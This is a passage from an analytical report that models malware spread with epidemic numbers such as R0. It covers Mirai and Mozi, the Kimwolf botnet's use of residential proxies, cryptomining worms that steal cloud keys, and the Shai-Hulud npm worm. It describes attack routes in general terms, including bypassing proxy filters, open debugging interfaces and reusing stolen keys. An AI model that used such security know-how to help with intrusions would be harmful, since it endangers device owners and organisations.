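The effect of quarantine on R depends on how many infections the provider detects. In the 2019 study, Shadowserver reported about a tenth of the infected addresses that the telescope recorded. If quarantine shortens a tenth of infections by 60 percent, the average infection becomes 6 percent shorter and R falls by 6 percent. The effect could be larger, because a provider is more likely to detect the long infections that cause most of the spread.

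### How reboots and repairs change R

A reboot ends an infection but leaves the device susceptible. A repair, such as a patch, a new password or a replacement, also prevents reinfection. Both lower R by shortening the current infection, but only repairs take devices out of the susceptible population.

Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable devices. An infected device would infect 1.5 others a day if all the others were susceptible, and owners reboot each device every two days on average. R0 is then 3, and the number of infected devices settles at about 67,000.

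| Change | R0 | Infected devices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | stay at 67,000 |
| Owners reboot twice as often | 1.5 | fall to 33,000 |
| Owners also repair 1% of infected devices a day | 2.94, then falling | halve about every ten weeks |

More frequent reboots quickly reduce the number of infected devices, but the number goes back to 67,000 if owners return to their old habits. To eliminate the worm by rebooting alone, owners would have to reboot more than three times as often. Repairs hardly change R0 at first, but each one permanently shrinks the pool of vulnerable devices, and R0 falls with it.

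New vulnerable devices can offset the repairs. If owners repair only infected devices, the number of infected devices settles where repairs match the supply:

infected devices = new vulnerable devices per day ÷ share of infected devices repaired per day

With 200 new devices a day and a repair rate of 1 percent a day, the number of infected devices holds at 20,000. More frequent reboots shorten each infection, but they don't change this number unless they push R0 below 1. Otherwise, the pool of vulnerable devices grows until as many are infected at once as before.

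By the same calculation, Mozi needs 125 new vulnerable devices a day to stay at about 12,500 infected devices if 1 percent are repaired each day. If nearly 10 percent of its victims stopped catching it each day, as happened among the unwarned customers in the provider's experiment, it would need about 1,200. Mozi could therefore persist on a small supply of old equipment where owners rarely repair anything.

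## Crossings among PCs, phones and home devices

Mirai and Mozi find victims by probing internet addresses, so they can infect only devices that accept connections from outside the home. Home routers block such connections to most PCs, phones and televisions. Malware has reached these devices in other ways, such as through memory cards, cables and software that their owners installed. Several of these crossings had little effect, but in late 2025 a botnet called Kimwolf infected about two million TV boxes and similar devices behind home routers.

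### Crossings that ran one way

Cardtrap was a fake program for phones that ran Symbian, then the most common smartphone system. In September 2005, the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure reported that Cardtrap disabled programs on the phone and copied two Windows worms to its memory card. A PC could become infected if the owner moved the card to it, but Windows did not usually start programs from a memory card on its own. The worms could not put Cardtrap on a phone, and Cardtrap could not spread from one phone to another. Nobody seems to have published a count of victims. Cardtrap faded without any takedown, and from 2006 new Symbian phones had stricter limits on which programs could be installed.

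WireLurker crossed from Macs to iPhones. In November 2014 the American security company Palo Alto Networks found it hidden in 467 Mac programs in a Chinese app store. Users had downloaded these programs 356,104 times in about six months. When someone connected an iPhone to an infected Mac by USB cable, WireLurker installed software on the phone. It could not spread from a phone to any other device, or from one Mac to another. No count of infected phones exists, and the number of downloads is only a rough guide to how many Macs were infected. Apple blocked the programs almost at once, and Chinese police arrested three suspects the same month.

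In early 2017 researchers found a Windows program that guessed the passwords of Linux-based home devices and installed Mirai on them. Kaspersky recorded attacks using it on about 500 systems in the first weeks of that year. Infected home devices then spread Mirai to one another as usual but could not infect Windows PCs. Kaspersky worked with hosting companies and national response teams to shut down the control servers.

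In the matrix model, a one-way crossing widens an outbreak's reach without changing R0. WireLurker fits this almost trivially, because neither Macs nor iPhones infected their own kind, so R0 was zero and every infected Mac was a seed. Cardtrap gave two existing Windows worms another way to reach PCs but did not change their ability to spread from there.

The Windows program is a better test, because Mirai was already spreading among home devices. If the crossing had raised R0, the number of infected devices should have grown or at least declined more slowly. The number was falling at the time, which fits the prediction, but 500 PCs may have been too few to make a visible difference.

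A one-way crossing can still make an outbreak much larger. Suppose each of the 500 PCs infected ten home devices a day, each home device stayed infected for half a day, and R among the home devices was 0.9. By the seeding formula, the PCs would keep an extra 25,000 devices infected.

These cases also help correct a bias in the evidence. Stuxnet, Conficker and Mirai are well studied because they spread widely, so they make crossings between kinds of device look more successful than they usually are. Even the known failures attracted attention mainly because they were novel. Crossings that were neither novel nor successful have left few records, so nobody can calculate what share succeed.

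### Devices that carry malware unharmed

A device can also pass on malware that cannot harm it. For example, an iPhone can carry malware written for Android. *Modeling malware propagation using a carrier compartment* (Guillén and del Rey, 2018) puts such devices in a separate class, called carriers. In its model, a device that encounters the malware becomes infected if it runs the targeted operating system and a carrier otherwise. Infected devices and carriers both spread the malware, but their removal rates can differ.

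Infected devices and carriers reach the same mix of new devices, so R0 is the sum of two terms, one for each class. Suppose that a device of either kind passes the malware to an average of 0.1 other devices a day, and that 60 percent of devices run the targeted system. Owners clean infected devices after ten days on average, but carriers only after 30, because nothing seems wrong with them. Infected devices then contribute 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6 to R0, and carriers contribute 0.1 × 0.4 × 30 = 1.2, for a total of 1.8. Because the carriers' term alone is above 1, the malware would keep spreading even if owners cleaned every infected device immediately.

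The phones with Cardtrap were carriers of Windows worms, but they do not fit the model well. The model's carriers catch the malware from other devices, whereas these phones got the worms from a fake program that their owners had installed. No carrier class as large as the one in this example has turned up in measurements of real malware.

### How Kimwolf got past the home router

Kimwolf relied on residential proxy services, which rent out households' internet connections. A customer's traffic passes through a device in somebody's home, so it appears to come from the household's address. The software that does this is often hidden in phone apps or preinstalled on cheap TV boxes, and many households do not know they are taking part.

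A home router blocks connections that start outside the home but allows those that start inside. Proxy software connects to the proxy company from inside the home and then carries out customers' requests. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reports that Kimwolf's operators got around the filters meant to limit customers to the public internet. They could then send commands to other devices in the home as if they were on its Wi-Fi. Many unofficial Android TV boxes accept such commands without a password because their makers left a testing tool switched on.

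Owners and manufacturers often assume that a device behind a router needs little protection of its own. That assumption is safe only if every other device on the network is trustworthy, including visitors' devices. KrebsOnSecurity gives the example of a guest whose phone has proxy software hidden in an app. By the time the guest leaves, the host's photo frame and TV box may both be infected with Kimwolf.

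In that example the phone only relays the operators' traffic and never catches Kimwolf, so it is not a carrier in Guillén and del Rey's sense. In many other homes the proxy and the victim were the same device. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by the security company Synthient, describes requests that pointed back to the device running the proxy software. A TV box sold with that software preinstalled could therefore catch Kimwolf without any crossing between devices.

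Infoblox, which handles internet lookups for large organisations, has some evidence of how often the operators tried to cross. It saw lookups of a Kimwolf domain from about 5 percent of its customers in September 2025. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by the following January, nearly 25 percent had made at least one Kimwolf-related lookup since the start of October. Infoblox explained that a lookup meant someone had used a device, perhaps a phone or a laptop, to probe the local network, not that the probe had found a victim. The figures therefore reflect attempted crossings rather than the successful ones counted in K.

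### Size, devices and countries

Kimwolf had been active since August 2025 and grew quickly from October. Researchers at the network company Lumen counted 800,000 infected devices by mid-October (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly all the devices in the initial surge were for sale on a single proxy service. In early December, Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, told KrebsOnSecurity that the botnet had almost doubled in a week.

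*Kimwolf Exposed*, by XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, gives the most detailed count. XLab took over one of Kimwolf's control domains and used it as a sinkhole, recording about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. The count peaked when somebody disabled some of the other control servers, which sent more infected devices to XLab's. The three-day total of 2.7 million addresses probably counts many devices more than once.

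Synthient estimated at the turn of the year that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices. Synthient saw about 12 million IP addresses a week, so counting addresses would overstate the number of devices roughly sixfold, similar to the overcount for Torpig. The figure in the US charges against the alleged operator is lower, at over one million devices, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*.

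About two thirds of the devices Kimwolf infected were Android TV boxes. The rest included digital photo frames, tablets and web cameras. A Lumen researcher told CyberScoop that no other botnet had been able to reach this population. Kimwolf thus had a large class of susceptible hosts almost to itself, as Hajime briefly did when it began to attack MikroTik routers.

Researchers disagree about where the infected devices were. In XLab's data, Brazil had 14.6 percent of them, India 12.7 percent, the United States 9.6 percent and Argentina 7.2 percent. Synthient found large numbers in Vietnam, which is not among XLab's top 15 countries. The findings may differ because XLab saw only the devices that contacted its domain, and different versions of Kimwolf used different servers.

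The operators had a fuller view of the pool than the researchers. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, the lead American investigator, Peterson (2026), quotes messages that he attributes to the alleged operator. According to these messages, about 20 percent of the pool was in Brazil and 28 percent, or more than 700,000 addresses, was in the United States. The US figures imply a total of about 2.5 million addresses, which is close to the researchers' estimates, although the writer may have been boasting to customers.

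### Whether infected boxes became new entry points

Brundage said that after one takedown of Kimwolf's control servers, the botnet went from almost nothing to two million infected devices in a couple of days. That is nearly 700 a minute. Some of these devices probably still had an older copy of the malware that could no longer reach its operators. One of the later installation scripts that Synthient captured removed earlier versions before installing the new one.

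Kimwolf could grow this fast without infected devices infecting others. Its operators could reach devices in millions of homes by renting proxies from IPIDEA, a Chinese company that ran the largest residential proxy service. Synthient found about six million vulnerable addresses in IPIDEA's pool, and 67 percent of the Android devices there accepted commands without a password. Kimwolf infected vulnerable devices within minutes of their joining the pool. Most of the growth was therefore probably seeding, in which an infection arrives through a proxy that does not itself have Kimwolf.

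Transmission would also have occurred if infected boxes had served as entry points to other devices. This was technically possible, since XLab found that Kimwolf could relay traffic and run its operators' commands. The operators also sold access to infected boxes as proxies, and Synthient saw several larger proxy companies mix the boxes into their own pools. Anyone who rented such a box from a company with weak filters could have attacked the other devices in the same home. No published study counts infections that happened this way.

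Infections between devices on the same home network would not have made Kimwolf self-sustaining, even if they were common. An infected TV box can reach only the few other devices on its own network. If every infected home had two vulnerable boxes, and the first always led to the infection of the second, each home that the operators entered would yield two infections instead of one, and the spread would end there. In many homes the gain would be smaller, since the operators could have reached both boxes through the original proxy.

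For the outbreak to sustain itself, infected homes must infect other homes. One possible route is through Aisuru, an older botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's administrators appeared to be installing IPIDEA's software on infected devices, though IPIDEA denied having benefited from Aisuru. An infected router running that software could have given Kimwolf's operators access to the TV boxes behind it. If one of those boxes then found and infected an exposed router in another home, the infection would have spread from one home to another.

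The evidence suggests that the later versions do not create such a loop. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, discovered version 7 of Kimwolf on 3 February 2026 and found that the developers had removed all the code for scanning, exploiting flaws and guessing passwords. Unit 42 infers that separate programs now spread the malware, while the infected devices only relay traffic and carry out attacks. A separate program could still work through an infected box, but the box does not infect other devices on its own.

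Infected boxes may matter more for how long Kimwolf lasts in a home. An infected box can still give the operators a way in after a guest's phone has left or a proxy company has improved its filters. If the owner replaces one of two infected boxes with another vulnerable model, the operators could infect the new one through the remaining box. Proxy companies cannot prevent this because the traffic does not pass through their services.

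### Action against the proxy services

Synthient warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December 2025. IPIDEA, the main route for Kimwolf, blocked access to local networks on 28 December. This should have cut the seeding sharply, but it did not clean devices that were already infected. More than three weeks later, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the malware was still on millions of devices.

Kimwolf infections probably last much longer than Mirai infections, though nobody has published an average lifetime for them. XLab found that an Android app containing Kimwolf started itself whenever the device was switched on, so a reboot alone would not remove it. Synthient advised owners to wipe or destroy infected boxes. A wiped box may become infected again if it still has its factory-installed proxy software and the operators can find another proxy company with weak filters.

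On 28 January 2026 Google announced that it had taken legal action to seize domains that IPIDEA used to control devices. Google expected this to shrink IPIDEA's pool of devices by millions, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Lumen measured a 25 percent fall in IPIDEA's devices, which lasted for months. By early July the network had grown to nearly ten million addresses a day, which was more than before the action and about six million more than immediately after it.

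These figures describe IPIDEA's proxy network, not Kimwolf, but they matter for seeding because each proxy is a possible way into a home. IPIDEA recovered partly through links to other proxy networks, which gave it access to their devices. Lumen tracked more than 30 malicious proxy botnets that together had close to 20 million addresses a day. Many devices had several infections at once, so the same device can be counted in more than one botnet.

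The next large target was NetNut, an Israeli proxy service that security firms had linked to a botnet of at least two million devices. The FBI and its partners seized hundreds of its domains on 2 July 2026. KrebsOnSecurity quoted Brundage as saying that resellers of the large proxy networks had been far slower than the networks themselves to block access to local devices. Google warned that a proxy company that loses its own devices can buy capacity from competitors. Closing one service therefore removes only some of the ways into homes.

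### Action against the botnet

Attempts to cut the operators off from their devices began before the proxy companies acted. By mid-December 2025, unknown parties had disabled Kimwolf's control domains at least three times. The count at XLab's sinkhole then fell from 1.83 million addresses a day to about 200,000. The operators had changed the servers that their malware contacted, so most of the still-infected devices no longer reported to XLab. On 12 December they began to publish the servers' addresses through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company can delete.

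In February 2026 Kimwolf's operators tried to connect 700,000 infected devices to I2P, an anonymity network that normally has 15,000 to 20,000 active devices, and accidentally crippled it, according to the security company DataDome. If that was the whole botnet, it had shrunk by almost two thirds since the end of December, or by half about every four weeks. But the operators may have used only some of their devices, so the fall could be much smaller.

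On 19 March the United States seized control servers and domains belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, while Canadian and German police took action against the suspected operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* gives a combined figure of more than three million infected devices for the four botnets that month, but no separate figure for Kimwolf.

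By May, security experts had told Peterson that Kimwolf was running again after the seizure, with its control traffic hidden in the Tor anonymity network. Its attacks now measured less than ten terabits per second, down from about 30 at its peak. The drop may mean that the botnet had fewer devices, or that its operators were using fewer of them at a time. A draft email that Peterson attributes to the alleged operator claims 36.6 million infections, more than ten times any researcher's estimate. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested the man, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May.

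Researchers have published no count of Kimwolf infections since the March seizure that is comparable with those from December. They therefore cannot tell whether the number of infected boxes has been falling as owners replace them or whether the operators have made up the losses through other proxy services.

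## Cryptomining worms and stolen cloud credentials

Many companies rent servers from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cryptomining worms infect these servers and use their processors to earn cryptocurrency while the victim pays for the computing. Some also steal the keys to cloud accounts. With the right key, a thief can start new servers on the victim's account instead of finding more vulnerable ones.

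### The two routes of TeamTNT's worm

Much cloud software runs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any server. Docker is a common tool for running containers on one server, and Kubernetes manages them across a group of servers, called a cluster. Both accept commands over a network, and some administrators leave them open to the internet without a password.

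A customer's cloud account has its own bill and its own limits on how many servers it can run. A program uses an access key, which works like a username and password, to prove that it may act for the account. What a key allows can range from reading a few files to starting hundreds of servers.

Cado Security's *Team TNT* describes a worm from August 2020 by a group that called itself TeamTNT. An infected server scanned the internet for open Docker systems, started a container on each one it found and installed the worm there. The worm also looked for the unencrypted file in which AWS's command-line tool stores access keys, and sent a copy to TeamTNT.

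Cado sent TeamTNT decoy keys that would raise an alarm if anyone used them, but nobody had by the time Cado published its findings. Cado inferred that TeamTNT either checked stolen keys by hand or had automation that did not work. The worm could spread between Docker systems by itself, but crossing from a server to a cloud account may have depended on a person, so the theft of a key does not by itself count as a transmission.

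The test was short, because Cado published within days of seeing the worm spread, and TeamTNT may have recognised the decoys. But there is no good evidence against Cado's interpretation. *A cryptomining worm that steals AWS credentials* (2020), a memo by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, lists the use of stolen keys to break into other cloud services among its main points. The memo relies on Cado's research, though, and CERT-EU adds that it does not know whether software or people reused the keys.

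Cado found 119 infected systems on the public statistics page of a mining pool, a service that lets miners combine their work. The two cryptocurrency wallets Cado linked to the attacks had received about $300, or at most $2.50 per system. TeamTNT ran many other campaigns, so its total earnings were probably higher.

Smith, at Cisco's research group Talos, examined later versions of TeamTNT's scripts. Some searched local networks for Kubernetes clusters and installed miners on them, which gave the malware a new way to spread directly. Others searched more places for keys, including the temporary keys that AWS issues to its own servers, but still only sent them to TeamTNT and did not use them to spread through accounts.

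### Why a cloud account is a host class of its own

A thief with access to a cloud account can start a very large number of machines at once. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes thieves who began using stolen keys on 2 November 2025 and had miners running within ten minutes of entering an account. They sometimes created more than 50 container clusters in one account. They also set up 14 groups of servers, each meant to start with 20 servers and grow to as many as 999. The groups would have had 280 servers in total at first and nearly 14,000 at most, although an account's limits would normally stop the growth much earlier.

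Other stolen cloud accounts yield almost nothing. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a thief who tried five times to start a powerful server for AI work. AWS had none available, so the thief started a smaller one and shut it down after five minutes.

Keys for GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, vary just as widely in how much they open. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found 119 working GitHub keys exposed on public websites. Together the keys opened 9,720 projects, but a single key opened 3,496 of them and some opened none.

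Removal also differs, because servers that catch a worm over the internet belong to many owners, who clean them at different times. When a thief starts servers in one account, the account's owner can delete them all at once, and the provider can suspend the account.

Revoking the stolen key stops the thief from using it to start more servers, but those already running can stay on, and the thief may have other ways back in. The thief Brucato and Clark described had prepared a way to reconnect to a server without an AWS key. The thief had also acted under 19 identities within the account, including a newly created administrator, and any of them could have restored access. In the November campaign, the thieves switched on a setting that protects servers from accidental deletion, so owners had to switch it off before they could remove the miners.

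### An example with accounts and servers

Suppose a worm spreads among ordinary servers. Each infected server infects 0.05 others a day for ten days, or 0.5 in total, so the worm would die out if it spread only this way. But one infected server in a hundred holds a key that lets the worm start 100 new servers in the owner's account, all running the worm. The new servers hold no keys to other accounts, but they infect ordinary servers at the same rate until the owner deletes them.

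If the new servers run for ten days, they infect 50 ordinary servers. Each of those starts a chain of two servers on average, itself included, which makes 100. One of the hundred holds a key to another account. Each infected account therefore leads to one more, and R0 is exactly 1. Faster deletion lowers it:

| Time until the owner deletes the new servers | Further accounts per infected account | R0 |
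|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 days | 1 | 1 |
| 1 day | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 1 hour | 0.004 | 0.51 |

R0 here is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with three classes: ordinary servers, accounts and new servers. The owner has to shut the thief out of the account as well as delete the servers. Otherwise the account stays infected and the thief can start another hundred servers.

Even in the 20-day case, an infection that starts on one ordinary server has only about a 2 percent chance of reaching a usable key before the chain dies out. Some outbreaks fail even after opening an account, so the chance of a lasting outbreak is about 1.6 percent. Each ordinary server leads to 1.5 others on average, counting those it reaches through accounts. If each server instead infected an average of 1.5 others directly, with ordinary random variation, the chance of a lasting outbreak would be 58 percent.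 An investigator who observed 20 introductions of the worm would probably see all of them die out, and could wrongly conclude that R0 was below 1.

According to AWS, the servers in the November campaign mined cryptocurrency but did not search for other machines to infect. They were therefore dead-end hosts, and the thieves had infected each one directly.

### How quickly thieves use a key

For Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air*, researchers deliberately exposed AWS keys in public GitHub projects in 2023. A cryptomining group found and used them within five minutes. It then sent AWS more than 400 requests in seven minutes and started servers in several regions of the world. Getting from a key to running servers can therefore be automatic, although here the operators' own software did it, without an infected host.

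The researchers saw the full attack only because they had disabled a safeguard. GitHub scans public projects for keys and reports them to AWS, which quarantines each key by removing its most dangerous permissions. AWS did this within two minutes of exposure, before the thieves' first attempt. The thieves also ignored accounts that leaked keys repeatedly, so the researchers had to keep creating new accounts. Decoy experiments may therefore underestimate how often thieves use real keys.

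AWS does not always quarantine keys so quickly. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which a start-up developing a GitHub monitoring service put AWS keys in 75 private projects and made each public for between one minute and 12 hours. Someone first used a key after six minutes, but AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to quarantine keys. GitHub may check new files in a public project sooner than old files in a project that has just become public, which would explain the difference from Unit 42's result.

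Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, and in 134 cases they only checked that the key worked. The other five uses came from one machine, which listed some of the account's contents. Nobody started a server. The speed of first use is therefore a poor measure of how often a stolen key leads to anything more.

The place of exposure makes a large difference too. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* gives the fastest first uses in a set of tests by Cybenari:

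| Where the key was exposed | Fastest first use |
|---|---|
| npm, a library of software packages | under 60 seconds |
| PyPI, another package library | 119 seconds |
| GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes |
| A web server | 47 hours |
| Docker Hub, a library of containers | 6.9 days |

Typical times were presumably longer, since these are only the fastest.

All of these keys were in public places, whereas a worm takes keys from the servers it infects. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a closer case. Over five days in May 2026, attackers took decoy AWS keys from AI software left open to the internet, and they tested most of the keys in under 90 seconds. Thieves now evidently automate the check that TeamTNT may have done by hand, but confirming that a key works does not infect the account.

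### How long keys and miners last

Owners are much slower to remove exposed keys than thieves are to use them. In September 2025, Demir and colleagues searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and only about 10 percent disappeared in the first month after exposure. The average probably overstates how long a typical key stays public, because a search for keys that still work is more likely to find long-lived ones. But the keys were still exposed when the researchers found them, so their full exposure was longer than measured.

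The researchers then emailed the owners. Within 14 days, half of the exposed keys had gone from the websites, but removing a key from a website doesn't disable copies that thieves already have. Owners had revoked only 26 percent of the keys whose status the researchers could check, though the figure for AWS keys was 55 percent. After about six months, the overall figure had risen to 44 percent.

Keys that a worm steals from a private server could also last a long time, because GitHub's scans do not cover them. But once a thief starts hundreds of servers, the provider or the owner is much more likely to notice. The key and the infection of the account may therefore have very different lifetimes, and the lifetime of the infection is what matters for the table of invented numbers above.

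Investigators have counted miners without measuring how long they run. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, Unit 42 saw 474 miners working for the group that had taken Unit 42's decoy keys, and suspected that each was a separate AWS server. This five-week total doesn't show how many were running at once. The November 2025 campaign used a container image with more than 100,000 downloads, but the download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. If each account had 50 clusters of ten containers, and every container downloaded its own copy, 200 accounts would produce 100,000 downloads.

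### TeamPCP and PCPJack

A newer group, TeamPCP, launched a worm in December 2025 that spread through open Docker and Kubernetes systems, flaws in web applications, and Ray, which distributes AI work among servers. In *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, Morag (2026) identified 185 infected servers, almost all in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

Infected servers scanned the internet for more victims, but the malware came from the operators' servers. One server was the source of 182 infections and another of the remaining three. As with the original Mirai, shutting down the operators' servers could have cut R to zero. The count doesn't distinguish transmission by infected servers from seeding by the operators, because victims ran the same installation command in both cases. Activity peaked around Christmas Day and then largely stopped, perhaps because the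 operators moved on or because few open systems remained.

In a Kubernetes cluster, the worm tried to install itself in every container it could reach, and then set up a backdoor on every server. One infection in a cluster can therefore quickly become many, as in a cloud account. TeamPCP also mined cryptocurrency, but Morag found only 15 active miners, which made little profit. The group used its victims mainly to steal data, relay traffic and find more servers.

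On 28 April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a worm that attacks many of the same systems. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* shows that this worm does use some of the keys it steals. It collects the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, tries them on other machines that the victim has connected to, and installs itself wherever one works. The worm can therefore spread through stolen keys without any human decision. But these keys open only existing servers, so they let the worm spread only from one server to another.

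PCPJack also steals keys to cloud accounts and sends them to its operator. When it finds an open Kubernetes system or MongoDB database on the internet, it takes any keys stored there but does not install itself. These systems therefore do not count in K unless someone later uses the keys to spread the worm. Shai-Hulud, a worm that moves through software packages, used stolen keys to publish infected packages, so its thefts helped it spread.

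SentinelLABS gives no count of PCPJack's victims, and Morag's 185 servers come from a single count. Neither is enough to estimate R.

### Worms that evict their rivals

PCPJack begins by removing TeamPCP's malware from the server and reports to its operator whether the removal succeeded. SentinelLABS first considered whether a researcher had written PCPJack to clean up TeamPCP's infections. It now suspects a former TeamPCP member, but has no evidence of a connection. TeamTNT's later scripts also removed other miners, which would have used some of the processor's capacity.

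A worm loses an infection when a rival evicts it, just as it does when the owner cleans the server. Suppose owners clean 5 percent of a worm's infected servers each day, and a rival takes over another 5 percent. An infection then lasts ten days on average instead of 20, which halves the first worm's R. Evictions do not reduce the total number of infected servers, because each one replaces one infection with another. Anyone who counted only TeamPCP's infections would see the same decline whether owners had cleaned their servers or PCPJack had taken them over.

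Nobody has published an eviction rate for either worm. PCPJack's operator could calculate one from the reports it sends.

### Stolen access to AI models

Cloud providers also sell access to AI models, so a stolen key can be valuable even if the thief never starts a server. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who took cloud keys from a vulnerable web server and used a script that could check keys for ten AI services. They apparently meant to resell the access, a crime that Sysdig named LLMjacking. Sysdig calculated that a thief who used one model to its limits in four regions could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. The thieves would probably earn much less than that, but access to AI models might still be worth more to them than mining.

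The thief in Brucato and Clark's case checked that the victim's account was not recording the use of AI models, then ran nine of them at the victim's expense. Demir and colleagues found 181 working OpenAI keys on public websites. Most of the sites removed the keys within two weeks of being warned, but often did not revoke them.

An account that a thief uses only to run AI models is a dead-end host, however large the bill.

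Malware that tries to reach further machines has also targeted keys for AI services. SentinelLABS found a second set of tools on the server that distributed PCPJack. These tools collected OpenAI and Anthropic keys, along with many others, and sent them to the operator. They also tried to log in to up to ten more machines using ordinary login keys. No AI model took part in the spread.

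## Shai-Hulud: a worm that alternated between software packages and developers' machines

Most of the cloud worms sent the keys they stole to an operator. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, spread by itself using the stolen keys that let developers publish software for others to install.

### Why installing a package can run a stranger's code

Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made code for common jobs. A package registry is a public service that stores packages and delivers them on request. The largest is npm, which serves the JavaScript language. Its owner, GitHub, says developers publish more than 30,000 packages there every day.

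Most packages need other packages, so installing one can fetch many that the programmer has never heard of. For years npm ran any set-up script that came with a package, because some packages have to adapt to the computer they are on. Malware in such a script runs before the programmer has used the package.

When a machine installed a package infected with Shai-Hulud, the malware searched it for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. If the malware found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the packages that key could change and released them as routine updates. The machines were either developers' computers or build servers, which assemble and test software automatically and often download packages anew for each run.

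Packages are therefore a host class. They catch the worm from machines, pass it to machines and lose it when the registry withdraws the infected version. Neither class infects its own kind, so R0 is the square root of the average number of packages one machine infects times the average number of machines one package infects, as for computers and USB sticks. But a package can infect thousands of machines within hours, while a stick has to be plugged into them one at a time.

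### The waves of September and November 2025

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September and removed more than 500 infected packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, also put the number above 500 in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). On the same day, its Singaporean counterpart, CSA, counted just over 180 in *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). The larger figure is probably the number of versions, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

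GitHub also blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware. As long as the worm did not change, this stopped infected machines from infecting any packages, whatever keys were on them.

A new version began to spread on 24 November. According to Padhy's *Shai-Hulud*, the first infected packages appeared at 03:58 UTC and belonged to AsyncAPI, an open-source project. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, the last of them published at 18:00 the same day. The worm therefore spread through npm for about 14 hours.

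This version posted the data it stole in new public repositories (project file stores on GitHub), usually under the victim's own account, which made the outbreak unusually easy to measure. Unit 42 (2025) found more than 25,000 of these repositories under about 350 accounts, and Datadog found more than 500 accounts. Far more machines than accounts were infected, because the malware used an earlier victim's account when it found no GitHub key on a machine.

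The best count of infected machines comes from *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, which describes about 24,000 records, roughly half of them duplicates. Only 23 percent of the infections were on developers' computers, and most of the others were on build servers.

Nobody has published a count of the cloud accounts exposed. The malware was supposed to save cloud secrets in a separate file, but Wiz never found anything in that file and suspects a bug. A broader search of each machine's files still found hundreds of working keys, including some for cloud accounts.

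### One complete cycle

Postman, a company that makes tools for software developers, documented how the worm spread from package to machine to package. Chehab writes in *Root Cause Analysis* that one of Postman's build servers installed infected AsyncAPI packages at 05:00 UTC, about an hour after their release. (He dates AsyncAPI's infection four hours earlier than AsyncAPI does, perhaps because of a time zone conversion error.) The build had no file fixing which versions to use, so it installed the newest. The server held a key that could publish 17 of Postman's packages, and within 15 minutes the worm had released three infected versions of each.

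That evening the worm infected an engineer's laptop at the software company Trigger.dev. The attackers used his GitHub access for 17 hours, copying private code and then vandalising 199 branches, or parallel versions, of the company's projects. But the laptop held no publishing key, so the worm couldn't infect the company's packages or spread further from there. In the model the laptop was a dead-end host, although the company needed seven hours to restore its work.

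### Estimating the two crossings

If Wiz's roughly 12,000 distinct records each represent one machine, the average infected package infected 15 machines, or 3.5 if only developers' own computers count. The average infected machine infected 0.07 packages. The machine count may be too high, because a temporary build server can look like a new machine each time it starts. Counting by GitHub account instead gives at most 1.6 packages per compromised account.

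Very few of the infected machines published packages. If Postman's 17 packages per key were typical, about 47 keys would account for the whole wave, or one key for every 250 infected machines.

Multiplying 15 by 0.07 gives about 1 only because each figure is the inverse of the other, so the result, like the average from Stuxnet's infection trees, doesn't estimate R. Subtracting the packages that the attackers infected themselves gives a real average. If they planted the worm in 80 of the 796 packages, it spread to the other 716, or 0.9 for each infected package. The number of planted packages is unknown, though it includes at least AsyncAPI's, and Datadog thinks there were several points of entry. The average also covers the hours when owners and npm were already withdrawing packages, so it was probably higher in the first few hours.

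The mean of 15 machines describes hardly any actual package. Wiz found that two packages caused more than 60 percent of infections:

| Packages | Machines infected per package |
|---|---|
| The two leading packages | about 3,600 |
| The other 794 | about 6 |
| All 796 | about 15 |

The package with the most infections was one of Postman's 17, so a single build server gave the worm access to thousands of other machines. If those two packages had stayed clean, the average would have fallen from 15 machines to 6. R would have fallen by 37 percent, assuming their victims were as likely as others to hold publishing keys. A registry that can't protect every package equally should start with the most widely installed ones.

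### Packages recover in hours, keys in weeks

By withdrawing an infected version, npm protects everyone who hasn't installed it. Infected routers and USB sticks can't be removed centrally like this. The times below come from the projects' own accounts, from a summary of one of those accounts in ilert's *Postmortem Library*, and from Phoenix Security's *AsyncAPI Supply Chain Compromise*, which covers a second attack on AsyncAPI in 2026.

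| Infected packages | Time online |
|---|---|
| PostHog, November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| AsyncAPI, November 2025 | 7.8 hours |
| Postman, 13 packages | about 5 hours |
| Postman, 4 packages | nearly 11 hours |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | about 4 hours |

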